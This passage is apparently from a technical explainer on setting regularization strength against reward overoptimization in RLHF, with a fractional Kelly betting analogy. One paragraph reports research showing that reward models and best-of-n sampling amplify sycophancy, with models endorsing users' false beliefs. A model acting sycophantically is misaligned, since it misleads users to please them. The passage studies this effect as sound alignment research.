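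The best KL penalty, β = 0.23, gives the good summary only 84% of the time. The good summary's multiplier, e^(1/β), has to be large to make it much more likely than the bland one. But the garbled summary scores 3, so its multiplier is the cube of the good summary's. At β = 0.23, the good summary's multiplier is about 77 and the garbled one's is about 450,000, which raises the garbled summary's frequency from one in a million to about 5%. A stronger penalty leaves too many bland summaries, and a weaker one produces more garbled ones.

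Sampling also takes far more draws with a KL penalty than with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues use rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. The number of draws needed is roughly the largest factor by which the target policy multiplies any response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, this factor can be around 20 for a chi-squared penalty and around e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, for a KL penalty.

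Best-of-n avoids the exponential multiplier, and in the modified example best-of-100 gives the good summary 99.98% of the time. This agrees with another theorem from Huang and colleagues, which says that best-of-n is close to optimal when the good policy doesn't raise any response's probability, relative to the reference policy, by a factor much larger than the coverage C. A good policy that always gives one response meets this condition. Best-of-n falls behind when the factor is enormous for a few responses but C, which is an average, stays small.

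In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse a softer version of best-of-n that stays closer to the KL solution. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(proxy reward / temperature). They find that this softening helps most when the proxy reward is poor. Their measure of reward error is the mean squared error at very high temperatures and approaches the square of the largest error on any response as the temperature falls. Sharper selection with exponential weights therefore requires knowing the worst errors as well as the average ones.

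### Tests of chi-squared selection

Huang and colleagues use their rule in a method called inference-time pessimism, which selects among the reference policy's responses without training a new policy. It draws a set of responses, uses them to estimate m, and applies rejection sampling. Once β is set, drawing more responses cannot lower the true reward below the guaranteed level.

They compared it with best-of-n on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (college mathematics and chemistry) and MATH (harder mathematics problems), using correct answers as the true reward. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to Mistral-7B, the reference policy, with up to 8,192 draws. OASST is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is larger and more accurate.

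| Test | OASST: best-of-n | OASST: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-n | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −12% | +4% | +64% | +53% |
| MMLU | −2% | +1% | +22% | +25% |
| MATH | −20% | +10% | +102% | +91% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n made the policy worse on all three tests, and pessimism prevented this. With the stronger one, pessimism reduced the gain on the two mathematics tests. On one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so drawing more samples could only help and pessimism was unnecessary.

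The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen. They attribute this to the tests, which mark answers only as right or wrong. The best policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, a case where their theory predicts best-of-n will do well. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs. Pessimism was less prone to overoptimization than best-of-n over a fairly wide range of β, but avoiding overoptimization completely usually required tuning.

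### A known angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats choosing a policy as a geometry problem. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Each policy is then a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. A policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in the reward's direction.

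The difference between proxy and true reward is therefore an angle, θ. At an angle of zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. When training reaches a face of the shape and cannot continue straight, it moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

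Each such turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. A true reward at an angle of up to θ from the proxy can fall only if training is moving at more than 90° − θ to the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

The rate of gain is highest when training moves straight along the proxy's direction, where it equals the length of the reward vector. If θ is at most 30 degrees, training should stop once the rate falls below half of this maximum. If θ is at most 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of the maximum. If the rate only falls during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the training path.

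They tested the rule in thousands of small simulated tasks, including grids, cliffs, random networks of states, and branching trees. They generated the true and proxy rewards themselves and began training from a policy that chose actions at random. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

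The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In four out of five experiments there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

If distance gives each response a weight based on its probability under the reference policy, as chi-squared divergence does, the correlation r between the two rewards is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, whose sine is 0.6. The penalty weight of 0.6σ from Laidlaw and colleagues is therefore also a stopping rule, under which the policy moves away from the reference until another unit of √χ² adds less than 0.6σ to the proxy reward.

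Karwowski and colleagues also derive a penalty under which the optimal policy has the highest worst-case reward of any policy. It splits a policy's position into a part along the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it, and penalizes only the second part, at a rate proportional to tan θ. The same idea improves the correlation rule. In the earlier case with r = 0.8, the policy that multiplied probabilities by 1 + c·z moved exactly along the proxy's direction, so no deduction is needed and the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5c to 0.8c. In the three-response example, the improved rule selects a policy that gives the good summary 75% of the time and the garbled one 25%. Its guaranteed and actual true rewards are both 0.75.

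### What a trainer has to know

The correlation r and the mean squared error ε² describe only the reference policy's behaviour, so a trainer could in principle estimate them by having people judge a sample of its responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.8. Coverage is harder to estimate because it varies from prompt to prompt and depends on a good policy that the trainer has not yet found.

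Bounding the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' rule is even more demanding, because the angle counts every state equally, including those the reference policy never visits. A bound therefore requires some knowledge of the reward error everywhere. If the true angle exceeds the assumed limit, true reward may in the worst case fall as far as it would without the rule. If the assumed limit is too high, training only stops earlier than it needs to.

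The weight σ√(1 − r²) is especially sensitive to errors in the correlation r when r is high. If r is 0.95 but the trainer believes it is 0.99, the weight will be 0.14σ instead of 0.31σ, less than half of what it should be. The next table shows how much such a mistake can hurt the true reward, using Laidlaw and colleagues' results for different weights in their RLHF experiment. The reference policy scored 16.37.

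| Weight relative to the best one tried | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.20 | 14.22 |
| About one third | 14.05 | 12.73 |
| Best | 16.94 | 16.81 |
| About 3 times | 16.84 | 16.52 |
| 10 times | 16.71 | 16.33 |

A weight three times too low turned the gain into a large loss with either penalty. With chi-squared, a weight ten times too high still kept more than half of the gain, whereas with KL, a weight only three times too high lost about two thirds of it.

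Too much regularization sometimes made the policy worse than the reference. In the glucose task, where the reference policy scored −72.6, a chi-squared penalty on states and actions reached −47.5 at its best weight. A quarter of that weight gave −93.3, and five times that weight gave −113.3. In theory, too strong a penalty just keeps the policy at the reference. The drop in score probably came from the training process, which uses the discriminator's estimate of the divergence and multiplies any error in that estimate by the weight.

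## How far can a given amount of preference data support moving?

A trainer who cannot measure the reward error still knows how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues use that number to set the KL budget. In their model, the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies moving only about 2.3 nats further from the reference.

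### A limit set by the number of comparisons

The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant, and the policy must pick one of the relevant responses. Before any prompt arrives, the trainer collects M comparisons between pairs of responses, choosing the pairs without knowing their rewards. The reference policy ignores rewards, so its responses are average.

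Under these assumptions, a policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average true reward by at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same square-root limit that applied earlier to Gaussian reward error, used here for the true reward itself. The limit from M has a separate proof:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response. Choosing one of the others gains nothing on average.
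3. On average, a prompt makes at most 2pM of the compared responses relevant.
4. Even a policy that knew the exact rewards of those responses could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N independent Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further movement cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like ln(pM). They argue that slower growth gives up possible gains and faster growth risks overoptimization.

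The theorem does not prove that moving further from the reference policy does harm. To show what is achievable, the paper uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so optimizing the proxy harder cannot lower expected true reward. The declines in earlier experiments must come from something the ideal proxy lacks, such as the mistakes on unfamiliar responses that Gao and colleagues suspected.

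### A dataset that comes close to the limit

A trainer can come fairly close to this limit by concentrating the comparisons on a small set of responses. With 20,000 comparisons, the trainer can compare every pair among 200 responses and rank them all. If p is 10%, about 20 of the ranked responses are relevant to a typical prompt. The policy draws e^K of these at random and picks the highest-ranked. A budget of 2 nats allows seven draws, and the best of seven is on average 1.35σ above the mean, compared with the limit of 2σ from K.

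With a larger budget, the policy can pick the best of all 20 responses, for a gain of about 1.9σ. The limit from M is 4.1σ. The gain becomes a larger share of the limit as the dataset grows, reaching at least 71% in the long run. This construction also relies on a convenient reference policy, which chooses among the ranked responses with equal probability.

The next table assumes p = 1%. Its last column gives ln(p√(2M)), the divergence the construction can use. The theorem gives no guarantee for the construction below about 80,000 comparisons.

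| Comparisons | Upper limit on useful KL (nats) | Upper limit on gain | KL the construction can use (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ | – |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ | – |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | 2.6 |

Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on KL by 2.3 nats but the upper limit on the gain by only 14%. Doubling the limit on the gain from its value at 100,000 comparisons would require a logarithm four times as large, or about 800 trillion comparisons.

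The formula does not give a trainer a usable budget directly. At 100,000 comparisons, the table gives a fivefold range, from 1.5 to 7.6 nats, and on Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, a policy at four times the best KL had already lost its whole gain. The share p is also unknown, and mistaking 1% for 10% shifts the upper limit by 2.3 nats, as much as a tenfold change in the data. The rate of growth is more useful, because a trainer who has found a good budget for one dataset could add between 1.2 nats (the construction's rate) and 2.3 nats (the upper limit's rate) for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

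### The experiment

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Pairing the responses gave up to 300,000 comparisons, which the gold model labelled. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

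The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, it applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold score. Four curves, each with two adjustable constants, were then fitted to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for the smallest proxy with error-free labels.

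| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. The choice between them would matter more with more data. Increasing the data another thousandfold would add 1.1 times the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under ln M, but 0.85 times that gain under √(ln M).

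Replacing best-of-n with tilting, the exact KL-regularized solution over the 8,192 sampled responses, barely changed the fits, which stayed within about 0.01 of those for best-of-n.

They also tried noisy labels, sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 comparisons. R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and for the smallest proxy ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). In theory, noise does not change the upper limit, and the construction still works if the trainer ranks responses by how often they win. But the proof can treat the noise as negligible only when the dataset is enormous. With half a million comparisons, its allowance for ranking mistakes is still over 30,000σ if a response that is better by σ wins 73% of the time. The evidence that the law holds with realistic noise is therefore experimental.

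The experiment tests the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the budget rule remains untested. Finding each peak also required the gold scores, which a trainer does not have. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so more data always meant more prompts, and the results do not show what a trainer would gain from more comparisons on the same prompts.

The gold scores were not Gaussian either. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The law still fitted, which suggests that its shape does not depend closely on the gold scores being Gaussian.

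### When the same responses recur

The logarithm reflects the pessimistic assumption that the reward of one response reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Data can support more movement if the same prompts and responses recur. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed table of prompts and responses. The learner has n noisy numerical ratings of responses drawn from the reference policy, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

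Let G be the number of prompts, times the number of responses, times the largest factor by which the best regularized policy raises any response's probability. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner's shortfall from that best policy is

- G/(βn) when β is above √(G/n), and
- √(G/n) when β is below it.

Ji and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. If G is 1,000 and n is 100,000, the change occurs at β = 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.02 at β = 0.5 and about 0.1 anywhere below β = 0.1. Quadrupling the number of ratings would halve the β at which the change occurs, a much faster response to data than under the logarithmic rule.

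Their algorithm lowers the estimated reward of each response by an amount proportional to 1/√(number of ratings), so the policy avoids responses with few ratings. For tasks with many steps, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) find in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that with a similar deduction, the amount of data their guarantee requires grows linearly with 1/β instead of exponentially.

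Neither result is enough to choose β, because the shortfall leaves out the true reward a policy gives up by staying near its reference. A language model also has too many possible responses for a table with a separate reward estimate for each, so its reward model has to generalize from some responses to others. This can make each comparison more informative than the logarithmic rule assumes, but it can also spread mistakes.

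### Very little information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a set-up close to that of Aouad and colleagues, but measure information about the true reward in bits instead of comparisons. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some finite β give a better result than the best policy chosen with no information. The only condition is that some policies that look equally good beforehand differ in how good they actually are. The theorem does not identify the right β.

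Maximizing the proxy without any penalty requires far more information. The amount needed to avoid a catastrophe grows in inverse proportion to the chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is at most one in a million, the requirement is a million times larger, because the proxy must rank outcomes correctly no matter which ones turn out to be possible. This result also assumes that rewards are independent between single outcomes or between groups of similar ones.

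### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

The number of comparisons can't be used to tell whether the labellers share a bias. Suppose labellers prefer responses that agree with them, so the reward model correctly learns to score agreement 0.5 points higher, even when the user is wrong. If the reference policy endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and the responses are otherwise equal, the exact solution endorses it 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 65% at β = 0.25. More comparisons would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise without removing the bias.

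Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this case assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They show that under a strong penalty, the policy becomes more agreeable whenever the reward, averaged over the reference policy's responses, favours agreement. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On 30% to 40% of the questions, agreeing responses had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

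Another bias comes from the language model that developers turn into the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. In scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The difference between the Llama and Gemma versions disappeared only after about 100,000 comparisons, when reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. A gap also remained in another team's models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved part of the original model.

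*WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that one bias, the influence of writing style, weakened as data and model size grew. But performance on subjective judgements did not improve with more training data, and the cause is still unclear.

### When no available reward function is right

Even unbiased ratings leave an error if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* measures this error by ζ, the largest gap between the true reward and the best available reward function, over all prompts and responses. The learner answers T prompts in turn and receives a noisy rating after each answer. Its total shortfall is at most a constant times

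(1/β) × (complexity term + T × ζ²).

The complexity term depends on how varied the available reward functions are. It typically grows logarithmically with T, so its share per prompt shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The misspecification term leaves a shortfall of up to about ζ²/β per prompt, however long training lasts. Ignoring the constant, with rewards between 0 and 1 and ζ = 0.1, this shortfall is 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 0.02. In tasks with several steps, the misspecification bound also grows with the cube of the number of steps.

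The error is squared because the penalty limits how strongly the policy can react to it. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to ensure that the learner's estimate is never below the true reward. The shortfall is then at most the average squared error under the learner's policy, divided by β. The bonus has to include ζ, so the learner must know ζ or try a range of values for it.

This shortfall is again relative to the best regularized policy. To compare with a good policy that lies K nats from the reference, add the penalty that policy would pay, βK. With unlimited data, the total is about βK + ζ²/β, which is smallest at

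β = ζ/√K.

This has the same form as the chi-squared rule β = ε/√C, which assumes the error is known. So even with unlimited data, the trainer still needs to know ζ, which is harder to estimate than ε because it is the worst error on any response, however rare that response is under the reference policy.

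## What does fractional Kelly betting say about acting on an uncertain estimate?

Fractional Kelly betting means staking a fixed share of the amount that would be best if the bettor knew the true odds. Its theory addresses how far to act on an estimate that is right on average but imprecise, a problem close to the trainer's. The best share falls as the error grows, and is one half when the typical error is as large as the bettor's true advantage.

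### Kelly's rule and the growth curve

In 1956 John Kelly asked how much wealth a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated many times. Staking everything gives the highest average winnings on each bet, but the first loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly proposed maximizing the growth rate, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies wealth.

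Take a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and pays even money. The edge, μ, is the average profit per dollar staked on heads, or 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A bettor who stakes a share x of their wealth each time has a growth rate of

0.55 × ln(1 + x) + 0.45 × ln(1 − x),

which is highest at x = 0.10. At even money, the Kelly stake equals the edge. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, give the general formula, (pP − 1)/(P − 1), for a bet that wins with probability p and returns P dollars for each dollar staked. They also note that over an endless series of bets, a Kelly bettor's wealth almost surely becomes any number of times larger than that of a bettor with a different fixed stake.

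For a small edge, the growth rate at even money is close to μx − x²/2. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of the Kelly amount, so that x = fμ, this becomes

growth = maximum growth × (2f − f²).

Half the Kelly stake therefore earns 75% of the maximum growth, and twice the Kelly stake earns none. For the 55% coin, exact growth per bet is 0.50% at full Kelly, 0.375% at half Kelly and very slightly below zero at double Kelly. The approximation is less accurate for larger edges. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) works through a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is half the bettor's wealth. Halving that stake lowers growth from 0.13 to 0.10, close to the predicted 25% reduction, but doubling it means staking everything, so one lost bet leaves the bettor with nothing.

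### Adding estimation error

Now suppose the bettor has to estimate the edge from past tosses. The estimate equals μ plus an error that averages zero and has variance v. The bettor stakes a fraction f of the estimate, and bets on tails if the estimate is negative.

The average stake is fμ, so the average profit term is fμ². The average squared stake is f² × (μ² + v), because errors in both directions raise the average square. The expected growth rate is therefore

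fμ² − f²(μ² + v)/2.

Setting the slope μ² − f(μ² + v) to zero gives the best fraction:

f = μ² / (μ² + v).

At full Kelly (f = 1), expected growth is (μ² − v)/2, which is zero when the standard error equals the edge (v = μ²). The best fraction in that case is one half, and it earns half the growth available to a bettor who knows the edge. In general, the best fraction f earns a share f of the growth available to that bettor.

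After N tosses of the 55% coin, the standard error of the estimated edge is about 1/√N. The table shows growth as a share of the growth a bettor who knew the edge would get.

| Tosses observed | Standard error | Best fraction | Growth at best fraction | Growth at full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 20% | −300% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.9 | 90% | 89% |

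Fractional betting helps most when there is little data. After 25 tosses it turns a heavy loss into a small gain, but after 900 it hardly improves on full Kelly.

Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derive the corresponding result for an investor who knows how much returns vary but has to estimate their averages. With N assets and T periods of data, acting on the raw estimates costs the investor an amount proportional to N/T, however good the assets are. If this cost exceeds the possible gain, the investor does better to hold no risky assets. For a single asset, this happens when the standard error exceeds the edge, as with the coin. Estimating the variances and correlations too increases the loss, because it inflates the average position by a factor of T/(T − N − 2). With 25 assets and 120 months of data, positions would be 29% too large on average.

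### Fractional betting as a better estimate

Betting half the Kelly amount on an estimated edge of 0.20 is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on an estimate of 0.10. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, prove more generally that a fractional Kelly investor holds the same portfolio as a full Kelly investor who has moved every estimated return part of the way towards the interest rate on safe assets. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and it often makes estimates more accurate because it reduces noise more than it adds bias.

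Because of the equivalence, choosing a fraction is a standard statistical problem. Rising and Wyner choose the fraction that minimizes the expected squared distance between the shrunk and true averages, which for a single asset is again μ²/(μ² + v).

This formula is circular, because a bettor who knew μ would not need to estimate it. Rising and Wyner replace the unknown quantities with estimates, which for one asset gives a fraction of

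1 − (standard error / estimated edge)².

Under a practical version of the rule, a bettor stakes 75% of the Kelly amount when the estimate is two standard errors above zero, and nothing when it is at most one standard error above zero. This version is less dependable than the formula it approximates, because a lucky run of tosses raises both the estimate and the fraction of the Kelly amount staked.

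Rising and Wyner tested the idea on simulated returns based on large American stocks from 1999 to 2010, with 25 randomly chosen stocks in each of 1,000 trials. One investor shrank the average returns and estimated the correlations. Another used the raw averages but knew the true correlations. The first investor lost far less growth. Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly works mainly by reducing estimation error rather than risk. *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios* (Han, Yu and Mathew, 2019) derives a shrinkage formula directly from the growth that an investor can expect to lose.

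### Results from sports betting

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that a bettor who has only an estimate of the probability of winning should stake less than Kelly's formula prescribes. They compare several ways to calculate the reduction, including one simple enough to work out by hand. Their reduced bets did better than ordinary Kelly bets in a simulation and on tennis betting data. They also consider other attitudes to risk, under which uncertainty can be a reason to bet more.

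Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, using real odds and the predictions of existing statistical models. They chose each strategy's settings on one set of matches, tested them on another, and repeated the test 1,000 times with the matches in random order. They counted a bettor as ruined if wealth ever fell below 0.01% of its starting value.

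| Sport | Model's accuracy | Bookmaker's accuracy | Full Kelly: ruined | Full Kelly: median final wealth | Fractional Kelly: ruined | Fractional Kelly: median final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | 51.2% | 50.3% | 0.6% | 4.11 | 0% | 3.39 |
| Basketball | 68% | 70% | 100% | 0.00001 | 0% | 2.4 |
| Football | 52.3% | 53.7% | 100% | 0.000000002 | 0% | 10.05 |

Final wealth is shown as a multiple of the starting amount. In horse racing, the betting public set the odds, and the model was slightly better than the odds. Betting only a fraction of the Kelly stake there lost a typical bettor some profit. In basketball and football, the model was worse than the bookmaker. Betting the full Kelly stake led to certain ruin, while betting a fraction of it made a profit.

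Full Kelly does so badly with a weak model because the bettor stakes most on the matches where the model's estimates are most favorable, and those estimates are often wrong. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, because the bettor stakes large amounts on overestimated bets and little or nothing on underestimated ones.

The fractions in this experiment came from past matches with known results. A trainer could copy the method only with earlier training runs whose true rewards were known.

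### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian bettor begins with a prior, a probability for each possible size of the edge, and updates it after each toss to get a posterior. For a given stake on a single bet, the expected logarithm of wealth depends only on the bettor's average probability of heads. Two bettors with an average of 55% should therefore stake the same amount, even if one is certain the probability is 55% and the other thinks it could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, prove that the best stake for repeated bets is a linear function of the posterior mean. On this view, the posterior already accounts for the uncertainty, so there is no reason to reduce the stake further.

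Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, reconciles the two positions. Suppose that edges vary from bet to bet around an average of zero, with variance s². The best fraction of the raw estimate is then

s² / (s² + v),

which is exactly the factor by which a Bayesian shrinks the raw estimate to get the posterior mean. Fractional Kelly on the raw estimate and full Kelly on the posterior mean are the same bet. This version of the formula also avoids the circularity, since it needs only the typical size of edges and not the size of this one.

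For example, suppose edges are typically about 0.10 in size and a coin lands heads 60 times in 100. The raw estimate of the edge is then 0.20, with a standard error of 0.10. The posterior mean is half the raw estimate, or 0.10, so the right stake is 10% of wealth. A bettor who then applied half Kelly to the posterior mean would stake 5% and give up a quarter of the expected growth.

A simulation in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) shows that shrinking twice reduces growth. Metel drew the true strength of each predictive factor at random around its estimate, so the estimates behaved like posterior means and needed little further correction. The totals below are the expected logarithmic growth over four sets of 2,500 trials.

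| Bets based on | Total growth |
|---|---|
| True probabilities | 27.5 |
| Probabilities averaged over the uncertainty, full Kelly | 18.5 |
| Point estimates, full Kelly | 18.1 |
| Point estimates, half Kelly | 13.3 |

Half Kelly earned 73% of what full Kelly did with the same estimates, close to the 75% that the growth curve predicts for halving a correct stake. Metel also tried choosing bets to maximize the growth that the bettor would reach with 90% probability, but this earned only 12.2.

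But real posteriors often leave something out. Kan and Zhou compare acting on raw estimates with a Bayesian rule that starts from a flat prior, which treats all possible average returns as equally plausible. Whatever the true averages are, the Bayesian rule does better than acting on raw estimates, and another rule does better still. A flat prior accounts for noise in the data but not for the rarity of large edges.

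A prior can also be informative and wrong. Suppose a bettor believes that s² is four times v and shrinks the raw estimate to 80% of its value. If s² really equals v, the bettor should have shrunk the estimate to 50%, and should stake only 62.5% (0.5/0.8) of the calculated amount. A second reduction is justified to the extent that the first was too small. Settled bets can show that it was too small, for instance if coins that the bettor gave a 60% chance of heads come up heads only 55% of the time.

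Li also derives a limit on the fraction from the complexity of the bettor's model. The more parameters a trader fits to the same data, the noisier the estimate. Suppose a trader fits 10 parameters to 1,000 independent periods of data, in a market where no strategy's average profit per period exceeds a tenth of its standard deviation. The variance of the estimation error is then at least 10/1,000, or 0.01, while the variance of true edges is at most 0.1², also 0.01. This trader should bet at most half Kelly. That ceiling is not universal and applies to traders whose models are as complex as their data can support.

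### From stakes to regularization strength

These results are about bets and investments. The parallels with trained policies below are inferences from the mathematics and do not appear in the betting papers. Li comes closest by proving that the same fraction is best for any objective with the same quadratic shape.

The closest parallel is with a KL penalty. Suppose a trainer would choose a strength β₀ even if the reward were perfect, perhaps to keep the model's responses varied. As before, let true reward and reward error be independent and Gaussian, with variances V and E. The expected true reward of a response is then its proxy reward times V/(V + E). A trainer could multiply every proxy reward by this factor and keep β₀. Since only the ratio of reward to β affects the solution, this gives the same policy as using the raw proxy with

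β = β₀ × (V + E) / V.

Multiplying the reward by β₀/β is therefore the same as raising the regularization strength from β₀ to β, just as shrinking an estimated edge to a fraction of its value is the same as betting that fraction of the Kelly stake.

The gains also match those from the coin after 100 tosses, where betting at full strength earns nothing and betting at half strength earns half of what is possible with full knowledge. Suppose V, E and β₀ all equal 1, and the trainer's gain is the rise in true reward minus β₀ times the KL divergence. Training on the proxy at full strength (β = 1) raises true reward by 1 with a KL divergence of 1 nat, for a net gain of zero. Training at half strength (β = 2) raises true reward by 0.5 with a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, for a net gain of 0.25. This is half the gain of 0.5 from training on the true reward itself.

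A trainer can use this argument to decide how much to multiply β₀ by, but not to justify adding a penalty where there was none. If β₀ is zero, β is also zero. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which response has the highest score.

### When the location of the peak is uncertain

The other parallel is with best-of-n sampling, where Gao and colleagues' curve for the gain in true reward, a·d − b·d², has the same shape as μx − x²/2, with the distance d in place of the stake x.

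If the trainer knows b but not a, the expected gain is highest at the average of the possible peaks. This is the Bayesian bettor's result, so uncertainty about a is no reason for extra caution. Uncertainty about b, which determines how fast true reward turns down, has a different effect.

Suppose the gain is 2d − b·d², and b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The gain peaks at d = 2 if b is 0.5 and at d = 0.5 if b is 2, so the average of the two peak positions is d = 1.25. But the expected gain is 2d − 1.25d², which peaks at d = 0.8.

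| Distance | KL (nats) | Gain if b = 0.5 | Gain if b = 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.72 | −0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | −4.00 | −1.00 |

The best distance from the reference is 64% of the average peak, and its KL divergence is 41% as large as at that peak. A trainer who aimed for the average peak would gain 0.55 on average instead of 0.80, and would make the policy worse than the reference half the time.

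This caution comes from averaging the two curves and then finding the peak, as a Bayesian would, instead of averaging the two peaks. It does not shrink a posterior twice. The two results differ because an overshoot loses much more on the steeper curve than extra distance gains on the flatter one. When a is known, the best distance is the harmonic mean of the possible peaks, which small values dominate. If b had a 90% chance of being 0.5 and a 10% chance of being 20, the average peak would be at 1.8 but the best distance would be 0.41.

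In this example, the best cautious guess gives an average gain of 0.80. Measuring the reward error to learn b before choosing would raise that by more than half, to 1.25, because the trainer could then stop at the right peak in each case.

For the reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b·ln d), uncertainty about either coefficient is a reason to choose a distance below the average of the possible peaks. Suppose a is equally likely to be three or four times b. The peak is then at about 7.4 or 20, with an average of 13.7. The best single distance is 12.2 if the uncertainty is in a and 11.3 if it is in b. The reduction is smaller than in the best-of-n example partly because the possible values are closer together, and partly because this curve falls more gently beyond its peak.

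### Where the analogy fails

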